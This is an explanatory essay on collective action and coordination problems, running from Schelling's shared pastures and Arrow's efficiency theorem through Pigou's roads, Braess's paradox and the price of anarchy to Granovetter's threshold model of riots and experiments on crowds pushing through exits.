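A commons is a resource that anyone may use, such as a shared pasture. A herder who adds a cow gets all the profit from it but shares the damage from overgrazing with every other herder. Garrett Hardin's 1968 lecture "The Tragedy of the Commons" made this problem famous.

In Schelling's version, each herder chooses between two common pastures. Suppose 100 herders have one cow each. A cow in the meadow yields $100 minus $1 for every cow there, and a cow on the hillside yields $50 minus 25 cents for every cow there.

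| Cows in the meadow | Cows on the hillside | Each meadow cow yields | Each hillside cow yields | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | $40 | $40 | $4,000 |
| 40 | 60 | $60 | $35 | $4,500 |

Herders move until both pastures yield the same per cow, which happens with 60 cows in the meadow. The total yield would be highest with 40 there, but the 20 herders who would have to move and the 40 already on the hillside would get $5 less than at the equilibrium. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, no group can gain by moving to the hillside together, so the herders left in the meadow would have to pay those on the hillside. If each of the 40 in the meadow pays $15, each of the 60 on the hillside gets $10, and everyone ends up with $45.

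The curves in this case have opposite slopes, because a cow that moves from the meadow to the hill benefits the cows still in the meadow and takes grass from the cows on the hill. The beach and the park were also a commons, but the park's curve was flat. Two alternative roads have the same structure.

### Which outcomes need enforcing

Schelling concluded that economists had focused too much on the prisoner's dilemma, which fascinated people because its equilibrium is inefficient. Crossing payoff curves, a commons and a failure to reach critical mass can also lead to bad equilibria, so he thought the general problem was any equilibrium that people could improve on by acting together.

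Schelling thought a more important distinction was whether the better outcome would last without enforcement. If everyone is happy to drive on the right once others do, or to change their clocks on the same day, they only need a way to switch together, and an announcement may be enough. But in a prisoner's dilemma, or on the shared pastures, people have a reason to abandon the better outcome as soon as they reach it. They need an enforceable contract, a central decision, or some way of making each person's choice depend on everyone else's. He called the prisoner's dilemma "a special, but not very special, subclass" of these cases.

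The hockey players fit either description. If a bareheaded player always had an advantage, the league would have to keep enforcing its rule. But if the main drawback of a helmet was ridicule, the ridicule would fade as more players wore one, and the practice could sustain itself. Before the rule, 70% of players wore helmets, which counts against the simple prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody would. The league may already have been near or past a critical mass, or players may have differed in how much they disliked helmets. What happened after 1979 doesn't settle the question, because new players had to wear helmets and the bareheaded veterans were retiring.

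A rule can also change the payoffs. Schelling pointed out that wearing a helmet voluntarily may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. He had also read about high school boys who wouldn't rent a tuxedo for a dance by choice, but liked the idea of being forced to.

Solving a group's problem is not always good for people outside the group. Schelling noted that the people who need to organise may be racketeers enforcing a code of silence or companies forming a monopoly. Members of a price-fixing cartel face a prisoner's dilemma because each could win customers by cutting prices, but customers are better off if the cartel fails.

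### When choices do add up

Individually best choices add up most easily when what is good for the chooser is also good for everyone else. Schelling sorted diagrams of two straight lines into twelve types, according to how their four end points rank. Three types have a single equilibrium that everyone prefers to any other outcome. Another three have two equilibria, and generally everyone prefers the same one. In two types, the prisoner's dilemma and one in which the lines cross, everyone would prefer some other outcome to the only equilibrium. In the other four, no alternative is better for everyone, though another outcome may have a higher total payoff. These counts don't indicate how common each type is in life.

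Markets are the most important case in which choices affect other people and can still add up to a good collective result. When somebody buys a loaf of bread, there is one fewer for everyone else. But the buyer has to pay a price, which in a competitive market reflects what the loaf is worth to others and what it costs to make. Bathers, by contrast, pay nothing for the space they take up on the beach.

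The economist Kenneth Arrow set out the conditions precisely in *The Organization of Economic Activity* (1969). He considers an economy in which households and firms all face the same known prices, which none of them can influence. Households buy what they like best within their budgets, firms maximise profits, and supply equals demand. If there is also a market for everything that matters to anyone, this equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that it allows no Pareto improvement. The condition about markets rules out externalities, because it requires that each household's welfare depends only on what it buys and that each firm's options don't depend on what others do.

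To prove this, suppose some other arrangement made one household better off and none worse off. The household that gains must be getting goods that would have cost more than its budget, because otherwise it would have bought them already. The others must be getting goods worth at least as much as what they had, or they could have done as well for less and spent the difference on something else they wanted. So the new arrangement costs more in total, at market prices, than everything households bought before. But firms were already earning the highest profits they could at those prices, so the economy cannot produce goods worth more, and the better arrangement is impossible.

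The result is weaker than it may sound, because an economy in which one person owns nearly everything can be efficient in this sense, since any redistribution would make that person worse off. Arrow wrote that the result gives no reason to accept what the market produces unless people also accept the distribution of income. A further theorem shows that any efficient outcome can be an equilibrium if a government first redistributes resources, provided there are no large economies of scale. With large economies of scale, a competitive equilibrium may not exist. Arrow also thought the condition about markets was false in practice, because people cannot trade today most of the goods they will want in the future.

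In the 1978 book, Schelling described the free market as the special case of "knowledgeable voluntary exchange of alienable commodities", meaning goods that people can sell. A bookseller may wish you had bought his book instead of somebody else's, but that doesn't mean he objects to the sale you made. The people at the front of the lecture hall do have grounds to object, because others moved behind them without asking.

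His word "knowledgeable" matters too. He discussed the economist George Akerlof's model of used cars, in which sellers know whether a car is bad and buyers don't. Suppose half the cars are good. Owners value a good car at $8,000 and a bad one at $2,000, and buyers value each at $1,000 more. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $6,000, the average of $9,000 and $3,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and buyers offer only $3,000. No good cars are sold, even though buyers value them more than their owners do. Arrow described the same problem in life insurance, where a company can't tell which customers are likely to die young.

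People who could all gain from a deal may also fail to agree on how to share the gains. Arrow imagined three people who can produce one unit each alone, four units as a pair, or five units together. Producing together is efficient, but any two can get four units by leaving the third out, so every pair will want at least four. Satisfying every pair would take six units, and there are only five. Bargaining theories avoid this problem by assuming that all three foresee it and split the five units equally, but real people may not.

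### The case for undesigned order

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued that economies can work well without a designer because prices pass on knowledge that no planner could collect. He called this spontaneous order. One of his followers, Daniel Klein of George Mason University, thinks people confuse spontaneous order with the patterns Schelling studied.

Klein (1997), in *Convention, Social Order, and the Two Coordinations*, distinguishes two meanings of "coordination". In the first, each person knows what the others are doing and wants them to do it, as when drivers all keep to the same side of the road. The second occurs in markets, where a blacksmith makes the shears used to clip a sheep and a weaver later works with the wool, though the two have never heard of each other. People in a market also don't always want the others to do what they do. A shopkeeper, for example, would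 be happier if the rival across the street closed. Klein thinks economists who study how customs or technical standards emerge are wrong to present their work as a rediscovery of Hayek, and that Schelling was careful to distinguish the two meanings.

The distinction also helps explain why coordination can be bad. Klein and Orsborn, in *Coordination in the History of Economics*, give an example of two drivers who each get 2 if both keep right and 1 if both keep left. They are just as well coordinated on the left, but worse off. When companies fix prices, better coordination among them makes the wider economy worse.

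In an essay for Econlib, Klein uses a roller rink to defend spontaneous order. A hundred people skate at different speeds with no lanes or instructions, and mostly don't hurt each other, because a skater who avoids a collision also protects the other person. A planner shouting directions through a bullhorn would do much worse, since he couldn't know who was losing their balance or wanted to go faster. Klein accepts that simple rules, such as a signal to change direction, are useful at the rink, and that air pollution may be different because the polluter's interests may conflict with other people's.

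Critics doubt that this offers much guidance on policy. *The Light "Between the Lines" Is Doing All the Work* (2009), a response to Klein in Cato Unbound, accepts that order can emerge unplanned, but calls this "practically useless" for advising a politician or voter and warns that it could become an excuse for ignoring injustice. *Coordination*, a paper on one of Klein's later books, argues that his standard for a well-coordinated society is too vague. Sugden (2024) points out that markets adjust only if people seek profit and the rules let newcomers compete, so even unplanned order may depend on laws being maintained.

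I think Klein is right about the roller rink, but the example works because of its payoffs, which have to be checked in each new case. In hockey, a player who left off his helmet to see better gained an advantage over his opponents. The argument against the planner with the bullhorn doesn't apply to the helmet rule either. The league didn't need to know how each player was skating, because it only told them all to wear helmets and left the rest of the game to them.

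Klein's stronger claim is that problems like these give people a reason to invent solutions, and this does happen. Schelling noted that guarantees, and dealers who want to protect their reputations, may keep the used-car market going. But a dealer can sell a guarantee to one buyer at a time, whereas a company that sold a hockey player a helmet could not also sell him the assurance that his opponents would wear theirs.

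## Why can every driver take the quickest road and all arrive later?

In 1920 the English economist Arthur Pigou used the example of two roads between the same places to show how drivers who choose their own routes can divide themselves badly between them. In a simplified version, 1,000 drivers make the trip each morning. One road is long and wide and always takes 60 minutes. The other is short and narrow, and its travel time is proportional to the number of cars on it: 6 minutes with 100 cars, 30 minutes with 500 and 60 minutes with all 1,000.

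The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, and it is quicker if anybody stays off it. So everybody takes it and needs 60 minutes. If the drivers split evenly, the 500 on the narrow road would need 30 minutes and the 500 on the wide road would still need 60. The average would fall to 45 minutes, and nobody would arrive later.

The even split doesn't last, because anyone on the wide road can save almost 30 minutes by switching to the narrow one. Each extra car on the narrow road delays every other car on it by 3.6 seconds. With 500 cars already there, the next driver saves about 30 minutes and delays the others by 30 minutes in total, so the group's total travel time stays about the same. After that, each switch delays the others by more than the driver saves. The last driver to switch saves nothing and delays the other 999 by almost an hour in total.

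The two roads work like the beach and the park, with the wide road corresponding to the park. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I*, a 2025 textbook, names them after the economists Pigou, Frank Knight and Anthony Downs. According to the toll formula in *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026), a toll on the narrow road worth 30 minutes of each driver's time would keep half the drivers on each road.

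### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. On Pigou's roads it is 60/45, or 4/3. The computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the ratio in 1999, and Papadimitriou later named it. A ratio of 1 means drivers choosing for themselves do as well as a perfect planner could. In the standard traffic model, where each car is a tiny part of the flow and roads never get faster as they fill, all equilibria have the same total travel time, so any of them gives the same ratio.

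Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that if the time each road takes rises in a straight line with the number of cars on it, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, however large the network is and however many places people are travelling between. Pigou's roads reach this limit.

Their proof starts from the equilibrium and removes half the cars from every road. On Pigou's roads, this leaves 500 cars on the narrow road and none on the wide one. Halving the traffic this way always gives the remaining cars the lowest possible total travel time. Suppose a road takes *a* minutes per car plus a fixed *b* minutes. One more car adds its own travel time, *a* × cars + *b*, and delays the others by a total of *a* × cars, so it adds 2*a* × cars + *b* to the group's total. With half the cars on the road, this equals the time the road took when it had all of them. At the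 equilibrium, every route in use took the same time and no other route was quicker. So with half the cars, no driver could reduce the group's total by moving.

Now we add back the other 500 drivers, who can take any roads. The first of them adds 60 minutes to the group's total, and each of the rest adds at least that much, because an extra car adds more time as roads fill up. Together they add at least 500 × 60 = 30,000 minutes. The first 500 drivers already needed 500 × 30 = 15,000, so any pattern takes at least 45,000 minutes in total, three-quarters of the 60,000 at the equilibrium. In other networks, too, the first half of the drivers account for at least a quarter of the equilibrium total and the second half for at least half of it.

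On real roads, delays stay small until the road is nearly full and then rise steeply. Suppose the narrow road takes 60 minutes times the fourth power of the share of drivers on it. Everybody still takes it and needs 60 minutes. But if a third of the drivers took the other road, the rest would need about 12 minutes, and the average for all drivers would be about 28. The price of anarchy is therefore about 2.15, which *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) gives as the worst case for the curves that traffic engineers usually use. With a tenth power it is about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the power increases.

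Roughgarden and Tardos proved a different guarantee that holds however steeply delays rise with traffic. Drivers who choose their own routes never spend more time in total than twice as many drivers would spend if a perfect planner assigned their routes. A version of the guarantee also holds for drivers who can only roughly tell which route is quicker.

### A new road that makes trips longer

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can slow everybody down. In the usual example, 4,000 people drive from Start to End, through either A or B. The drive from Start to A takes one minute for every 100 cars on the road, and the drive from A to End takes 45 minutes regardless of traffic. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

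Now the town builds a road from A to B so short that driving it takes no time. The first driver to go from Start to A, across to B and on to End needs about 40 minutes instead of 65. Others copy this until each of the two congested roads carries all 4,000 cars and takes 40 minutes, so the trip takes 80 minutes. Nobody wants to go back to an old route, because that would now take 85 minutes.

The new road creates a many-person prisoner's dilemma. The roads that slow with traffic take at most 40 minutes, even with every car on them, and the others always take 45, so the route using the new road is quickest whatever other drivers do. But when everyone takes it, they all arrive 15 minutes later than if nobody did.

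The new road can still help the group a little if few enough drivers use it. The first driver to use it saves 25 minutes but adds a car to a road that 2,000 people are using, which delays them by 20 minutes in total. The group gains from each switch until 500 drivers have made it, and loses from each one after that. At this collective optimum, the 500 need 45 minutes and the other 3,500 need 67.5, for an average of about 64.7. Most drivers are then worse off than before the town built the road, but if they all took turns, each would use it one day in eight and save an average of about 19 seconds a trip.

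The effect depends on the number of cars:

| Cars | Minutes per trip without the new road | Minutes per trip with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 | 40 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 90 |

With fewer than 3,000 cars, the new road shortens everyone's trip. With more than 9,000, the congested roads are so slow that nobody takes the new road from A to B. The new road makes trips longer only when the number of cars is between 3,000 and 9,000.

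Roughgarden and Tardos describe a mechanical version of the paradox, built by Joel Cohen and Paul Horowitz. A weight hangs from a spring, which hangs by a short string from a second spring fixed to a support. Two longer strings hang slack, one from the support to the top of the lower spring and the other from the bottom of the upper spring to the weight. If someone cuts the short string, the longer ones go taut and the weight rises, because each spring now carries half the weight instead of all of it. Springs don't make choices, so the paradox doesn't require drivers to be stupid or rude. The 4/3 limit applies here too, so cutting strings can never raise the weight more than a quarter of the way to the support.

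### How much time do real drivers lose?

These calculations assume that drivers look for their own quickest route. Laboratory experiments by Reinhard Selten, Amnon Rapoport and their colleagues support this, according to *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Jeong and Gastner, 2007). Participants chose paths through a network to suit themselves and did not try to reduce the group's total time. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) also suggests that city traffic is probably closer to the selfish pattern than to the best one, since drivers don't pay for the delays they cause.

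To estimate how much time drivers lose this way, Youn and colleagues modelled the main roads of three cities. Their map of Boston had 88 junctions and 246 stretches of road. They assumed a speed limit of 35 mph everywhere and delays that rise with the tenth power of traffic. A road at half its capacity has almost no delay, one at full capacity takes 20% longer to drive than an empty one, and one 20% over capacity takes more than twice as long. They then calculated the equilibrium and the best pattern for cars going from Harvard Square to Boston Common.

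The price of anarchy in Boston was highest, at about 1.30, with 10,000 cars an hour, which Youn and colleagues considered a realistic number. It reached 1.24 in London, for trips between Borough and Farringdon underground stations, and 1.28 in New York, for trips from Washington Market Park to the Queens Midtown Tunnel. The Boston result means that drivers take 30% longer than they need to, so they waste 23% of their travel time, not 30% as Youn and colleagues write.

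These are peaks, and the ratio is usually lower. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand* (2019) reports that in all three cities it is 1 in light traffic, fluctuates as traffic grows, and returns to 1 in heavy traffic. Pigou's roads show why. With up to 500 drivers, everyone takes the narrow road, which is also the best pattern. With 10,000, about 1,000 take the narrow road and the rest take the wide one, and everyone needs 60 minutes. The best pattern would save half an hour each for only the 500 drivers on the narrow road, which is 2.5% of total travel time.

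*When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) similarly shows that worst cases usually need a finely tuned amount of traffic. But it also shows that in some simple networks of parallel roads, the price of anarchy stays above 1 at every level of traffic.

Youn and colleagues calculated drivers' choices in a model and did not observe real drivers. They also gave every car the same starting point and destination, whereas real drivers start and finish all over a city. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, dealt with part of this problem by using traffic data from eastern Massachusetts to work out where people were going and how they chose their routes.

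Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, compared students' actual morning trips to school in Singapore with the quickest routes. More than 50,000 students carried sensors for a week in 2015 or 2016 as part of a national science project. The researchers divided the total time of the trips by the total that Google Directions gave for the quickest routes. The ratio was 1.11 using Google's times for heavy traffic and 1.22 using its times for light traffic. It was about 1 for students on buses and trains, but for those who went by car it was 1.40 using the heavy-traffic times and 1.94 using the light-traffic times.

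Neither of Google's times is the collective optimum. Google's time for light traffic is what a driver would need on fairly empty roads, and no arrangement could give that to everyone during rush hour. The ratio is therefore too high, and *When is selfish routing bad?* treats the Singapore result as an upper estimate. Google's time for heavy traffic makes the ratio too low, because it is the time on the quickest route given what everyone else is doing. If all 1,000 of Pigou's drivers carried sensors, their trips would take 60 minutes, Google's time would also be 60, and the ratio would be 1, although the true price of anarchy would still be 4/3.

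The study is better evidence on whether traffic is at an equilibrium. Monnot and colleagues compared students who lived within about 400 metres of each other and went to the same school at about the same time by the same means. At an equilibrium, their trips should take about equally long. Among those who were slower than the quickest, the median loss was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean about 6 minutes, after removing the top 5%, some of which were sensor errors. Yet more than 60% of students always used the same means of transport, and about 94% of those always took the same route. So the pattern was stable, but many students weren't on the quickest route. Some may not have known about it, while others may have preferred a cheaper or cooler trip, or one with friends.

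Comparing total times also requires an assumption about how to compare one group of travellers' costs with another's. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) models Zurich as 188 junctions and 525 stretches of road, with 14,178 trips taken from a simulation of one day. The price of anarchy changed depending on how those costs were compared.

Worst cases may also be less relevant than they seem because few commuters face a choice like Pigou's, between a road that takes an hour when empty and one that takes no time at all. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* adds a more natural assumption about people's routes to the model, which rules out Pigou's roads and allows stronger guarantees.

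### Closing roads

If adding a road can make traffic worse, closing one can improve it. Youn and colleagues closed each stretch of road in their model, one at a time, and recalculated the equilibrium. Most closures made trips take longer, but closing any one of six stretches in Boston, seven in London or twelve in New York made them quicker. The Boston stretches included parts of Charles and Main streets, according to Scientific American's *Removing Roads and Traffic Lights Speeds Urban Travel*. Gastner told the magazine that this works because "selfish drivers optimize a wrong function", meaning that their choices minimise something other than total travel time.

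The researchers warned that different starting points and destinations could change which roads were harmful, or how many there were. Closing Main Street might help the 10,000 drivers in the model but delay thousands of others the model left out.

The effect seems to have occurred in several cities. After Stuttgart built new roads in 1969, traffic did not improve until the city closed a section of one of them. Congestion fell in Manhattan when New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990. Traffic around the centre of Seoul sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway. In 2009, New York closed parts of Broadway to cars, which worked well enough that the city made the change permanent.

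These cases don't prove much about Braess's paradox, in which the same 4,000 people make the same trip and arrive sooner after a road closes, because closing a road can also reduce the number of cars. After a fire destroyed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, the city's other bridges carried more cars, but the total number crossing fell over the next two years. Some people had stopped making the trip or found another way to make it. In New York, some people may have left their cars at home because it was Earth Day. Separating the two explanations would require counting trips as well as measuring speeds. Youn and colleagues also noted that the evidence was sketchy, but thought the harmful roads in their model suggested that the paradox was more than an anecdote.

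New roads often fill up within months because people start making trips they didn't make before. This is disappointing if the aim was to reduce congestion, but the extra trips benefit the people who make them. In Braess's example, by contrast, nobody makes extra trips and everybody loses 15 minutes.

### The mattress and the accident

Some traffic jams do not depend on which route people choose. In his 1971 essay on micromotives, Schelling described thousands of cars driving home from a weekend on Cape Cod along a two-lane road. A mattress falls off a station wagon into the northbound lane. Every car behind has to wait for a gap in the southbound traffic to get around it, and the queue grows to several miles.

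Platt retold the story in *Social Traps* (1973) and explained why nobody moves the mattress. Drivers far back in the queue don't know what the problem is. Drivers near the front know, but they have waited a long time and want to get home, and stepping into the road may be dangerous. Drivers who have passed the mattress have nothing to gain by moving it.

Suppose each car takes ten seconds to get around the mattress, and there are 300 cars. The last driver waits 50 minutes, and the average wait is about 25. Someone could clear the road in two minutes, but the driver at the front loses only ten seconds by going around. The other drivers would pay for those two minutes many times over, but they have no way to make the offer. Steelman notes that Schelling thought many problems like congestion arise because it is too hard for people to make an exchange.

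Platt called this a missing-hero trap, because one person is enough to solve it. When he told the story to an Englishman, he was told that any English driver would have moved the mattress, because the English learn as children to take the lead. Platt also remembered a group of mostly Mormon students in Utah who drove up an icy mountain road in a line of 14 cars, and all stopped whenever one car got stuck. He concluded that moral training helps, but that the difficulty or danger of the job also matters.

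Schelling (1974), in *On the Ecology of Micromotives*, admired whoever invented traffic signals for seeing that self-discipline and good will were not enough at a crossroads. Polite drivers still needed a way of knowing whose turn it was. Without one, they lost time waiting for each other, and some crashed because they wrongly thought it was their turn.

Another traffic jam Schelling describes happens on the opposite side of the road from an accident. Nothing is blocking the lane, but every driver slows down to look. If each look takes three seconds, a driver with 300 cars ahead loses 15 minutes. Zeckhauser (1989), in *Reflections on Thomas Schelling*, uses this as an example of Schelling's skill at noticing patterns that others overlook.

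Few people would choose to wait 15 minutes for a three-second look at a wreck, but drivers don't get that choice. By the time they reach the accident, they have already lost the 15 minutes, and not looking would save them only three seconds. Schelling said that they feel they have earned their reward. When the driver at the front takes three seconds to look, the 300 people behind lose another 15 minutes between them.

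One driver could end the mattress jam by moving the mattress. Here, a driver who doesn't look saves each person behind three seconds, so the jam is almost as long as before. It clears only if nearly everyone stops looking or someone puts up a screen.

### When drivers know too much

Traffic reports can make traffic worse, even though drivers can't avoid a jam they don't know about. Schelling gave an example in a footnote to his 1973 paper. During an emergency on the highway, drivers have to choose between two unfamiliar routes. They guess, and about half take each. One route turns out to be slower, and the people on it would have switched if they had known.

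A traffic helicopter could tell drivers which road is quicker, but Schelling thought it "should keep its mouth shut" because it might send just enough cars to the quicker route to make both equally bad. He added that the effect would be more striking if one route always took the same time, as on Pigou's roads. If the 1,000 drivers there don't know which road is quicker and each toss a coin, they average about 45 minutes. If the helicopter tells them that the narrow road is quicker, they all end up taking 60. Before setting out, every driver should prefer the coin, because it gives them an even chance of 30 or 60 minutes instead of a certain 60.

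This works only because half the drivers happens to be the right number for the narrow road. If only 400 people were driving and they tossed coins, 200 would need 12 minutes on the narrow road and 200 would need 60 on the wide one, for an average of 36. If the helicopter told them about the narrow road, they would all take it and need 24. On these roads, the helicopter's silence shortens the average trip only when there are between about 670 and 2,000 drivers. Below that range, the narrow road has room for more than half of them, and above it, even half are too many.

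In Schelling's other example, a radio announcer gives dire warnings during a blizzard and urges people not to drive. Many stay at home, and those who go out find the roads surprisingly empty. If everyone had known how easy driving would be, they would all have gone out, and it would not have been easy. So an exaggerated warning can have better results than an accurate one, at least until people learn to ignore it. Schelling thought people might also subscribe to a service that kept them up to date, which would return the roads to the equilibrium.

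Navigation apps now show drivers the quickest route. Monnot and colleagues suggested that if students were slow because they didn't know that route, the network might benefit from better information. An individual student would benefit, since one who takes five minutes longer than a neighbour could save five minutes by copying them. But if everyone copied the same neighbour, the route would fill up, and the total time saved would depend on how much room it had. Youn and colleagues' estimates of the losses in the three cities already assume that drivers know everything about the roads and the traffic, so better information would not remove those losses.

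Drivers who know less can even do better. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) cites research in which simulated drivers used learning algorithms to choose routes in Braess's network. Each tried to shorten its own trip, but together they did significantly better than perfectly rational drivers would have. The paper itself is about using route recommendations to steer drivers away from the bad equilibrium.

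On Pigou's roads, an app designed this way would have to send half its users along the wide road. It could do this fairly by giving everyone the narrow road every other day, which would cut their average trip from 60 minutes to 45. But a driver assigned the wide road could save half an hour that day by ignoring the app. A rival app that always showed the quickest route would easily attract users, until all 1,000 drivers had it and their trips took 60 minutes again.

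## How do crowds reach outcomes that their members did not want?

People in a crowd often differ in what it would take to make them act. One person will break a window alone, while another would join a riot only if nearly everyone else had. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled these differences in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must do something before that person joins in. He adapted the idea from Schelling's models of neighbourhoods, in which people have thresholds for moving out.

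Granovetter assumed that people are rational, and that joining a riot gets safer as it grows because the police are less likely to catch each rioter. Someone who is angry and has little to lose has a low threshold, while someone with a good job and a reputation to protect has a high one.

Granovetter's main example is a square with 100 people in it. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and one by one all 100 join.

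If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the person whose threshold is 0 breaks a window and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Granovetter imagined newspapers blaming the original riot on a crowd of radicals and the lone broken window on a "demented troublemaker" whom solid citizens had ignored. But 99 of the 100 people are the same, and the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51.

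The second crowd could still riot. If a visitor broke another window, the two people with threshold 2 would join, then the person with threshold 3, and soon everybody else. So this crowd has two equilibria. A crowd of identical people can also have two when a practice needs a critical mass.

### Finding the equilibrium

Granovetter's method works for any set of thresholds. Let F(r) be the number of people whose threshold is r or lower. If r people are rioting now, F(r) people will be rioting a moment later. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the first crowd, F(0) is 1, F(1) is 2, F(2) is 3, and so on until F(100) is 100. In the second crowd, F(0) is 1 and F(1) is also 1, so the riot stops at one person.

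Small differences can also matter when thresholds follow a bell curve. Granovetter kept the average threshold at 25% of the crowd and changed only the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds are spread. If it is below about 12.2, no more than about 6% of the crowd ends up rioting. If it is slightly higher, nearly everyone does. Here are two large crowds on either side of that point:

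| Round | Share rioting, standard deviation 12 | Share rioting, standard deviation 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 4 | 3% | 7% |
| 8 | 4% | 16% |
| 10 | 4% | 45% |
| 12 | 4% | 100% |

In both crowds, about two-thirds of people have thresholds between roughly 12% and 38%, but the second has slightly more people with very low thresholds. When 4% of the first crowd is rioting, only 4% have thresholds that low, so the riot stalls. At the same point in the second crowd, about 5% have thresholds that low, so the riot keeps growing. If the spread of thresholds becomes enormous, though, the share rioting falls towards half, because about half the crowd would riot whatever others did and the rest never would.

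Chance can produce the same kind of difference. Suppose a city's people have thresholds from 0% to 99%, with 1% of them at each whole percentage, and 100 of them gather at random. The crowd has a 37% chance of including nobody who will go first, and another 14% chance of including exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%. So about half of these crowds produce at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly.

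The sociologist Seymour Spilerman found that American cities with larger black populations had more riots in the 1960s. Granovetter thought chance might help explain this pattern. Suppose one incident in ten grows into a large riot, wherever it happens. A town with one incident has a 10% chance of a large riot, and a city with ten incidents has a 65% chance of at least one, even if people in the two places are equally angry.

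Friendships also affect whether people join a riot. Granovetter considered a person with a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 are rioting. The person has 20 friends in the crowd, and 15 of them are rioting. If friends count double, the person in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. But friendships can also prevent a riot. When Granovetter's colleague added them to simulations of the crowd in which everybody had rioted, the most common result was a single rioter.

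### Do the rioters want the riot?

As Granovetter pointed out, a person's threshold shows when they will join in, but not whether they like the result. Someone who joins once 60 others have may have hoped for a riot or dreaded one. He took an example from the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most of the boys didn't think it was right to break the law and didn't particularly want to, but a boy who hung back after others had joined would lose status. Their thresholds for stealing cars were therefore low, and they ended up doing what most of them would have preferred not to do.

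Thresholds are also hard to measure before people act. In 1977 David Dozier tried to predict them using records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used birth control. He worked out how women's characteristics were related to their thresholds in 18 villages, then predicted the results in the other five. The threshold model predicted far better than standard methods when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they explained less than half. Granovetter warned that this was not a true forecast, because some of the information could not have been available in advance.

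### Cones in a bottle

People leaving a room through a narrow door all want to get out, but they can get in each other's way. In 1951 the psychologist Alexander Mintz studied this problem with a large glass bottle. In groups of about 15 to 20, each person held a string tied to a cone inside the bottle. Only one cone at a time could pass through the neck, so cones jammed if people pulled them at the same moment. In some trials, water rose from the bottom of the bottle, and people had to get their cones out before the cones got wet.

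When Mintz presented this as a group task, people took turns and there were no serious jams. When he offered each person a small reward for a dry cone and a fine for a wet one, jams became common. Accomplices who shouted to create excitement made little difference. Mintz concluded that people block exits because of what each stands to gain or lose, and that strong emotion isn't necessary.

Mintz thought taking turns at an exit was sensible as long as everyone did it. Once a few people push, those who keep waiting may never get out, so they have a reason to push too. This is like a critical mass, except that the practice that spreads is harmful. But the participants in his experiment risked only small change, and they pulled strings rather than pressing against other people's bodies.

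### Does pushing slow everyone down?

The best-known study of crowds at exits, *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic* (Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek, 2000), is a computer simulation. Each simulated person tried to move at a preferred speed and keep their distance from others. When people touched, friction made it hard for them to slide past each other.

Helbing and colleagues simulated 200 people leaving a room through a door one metre wide. People got out sooner as the speed they wanted to move at rose to about 1.5 metres per second, but above that they took longer. They reached the door together and wedged into an arch across it, and a bunch of them got out when the arch broke. If they wanted to move faster than about 5 metres per second, some were injured and became obstacles for the others. Helbing and colleagues called this the "faster-is-slower effect". It was weaker with wider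 doors. The researchers could not find suitable data on real escapes to test the model, and asked other researchers for it.

*Experimental evidence of the "Faster Is Slower" effect* (Garcimartín, Zuriguel and colleagues, 2014) reports a later test with people. Researchers at the University of Navarra in Pamplona asked 85 architecture students to leave a gym as fast as they could through a door 75 cm wide. They told the students not to push in five drills and allowed moderate pushing in seven. On average, one person left every 0.32 seconds without pushing and every 0.38 seconds with it.

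When pushing was allowed, the first ten or so people got out faster, but after that people repeatedly blocked the door for a moment. The drills with pushing consistently took longer, although the margins of error of the averages overlap.

In *Experimental proof of Faster-is-Slower in multi-particle systems flowing through bottlenecks* (2015), Pastor, Garcimartín and colleagues asked about 95 volunteers to leave through a 69 cm door while avoiding all contact, allowing light contact, or pushing gently. Each step towards pushing made people approach the door faster but lengthened the average gap between people leaving. Although the averages changed only a little, long blockages became noticeably more common.

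The same researchers found the effect in sheep rushing into a barn for food. In cool weather the sheep ran faster but took longer to get through the door. They also found it in 500 glass beads sliding down a vibrating slope through a narrow opening. On a steeper slope, the beads moved faster between blockages, but each blockage lasted longer. The effect therefore requires only objects that press harder against each other at a narrow opening, not fear or selfishness.

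The 2014 results show why people might push anyway. At the measured rates, 85 people take about 27 seconds to leave if nobody pushes and 32 if everybody does. Someone in the middle of the group gets out after about 14 seconds in the first case and 16 in the second. But if that person could push to the front while everyone else waited, they would save nearly all of the 14 seconds, and if they waited while everyone else pushed, they might leave last. The researchers didn't measure whether pushing moves people forward like this, but if it does, the students faced the same problem as spectators who stand up to see over each other.

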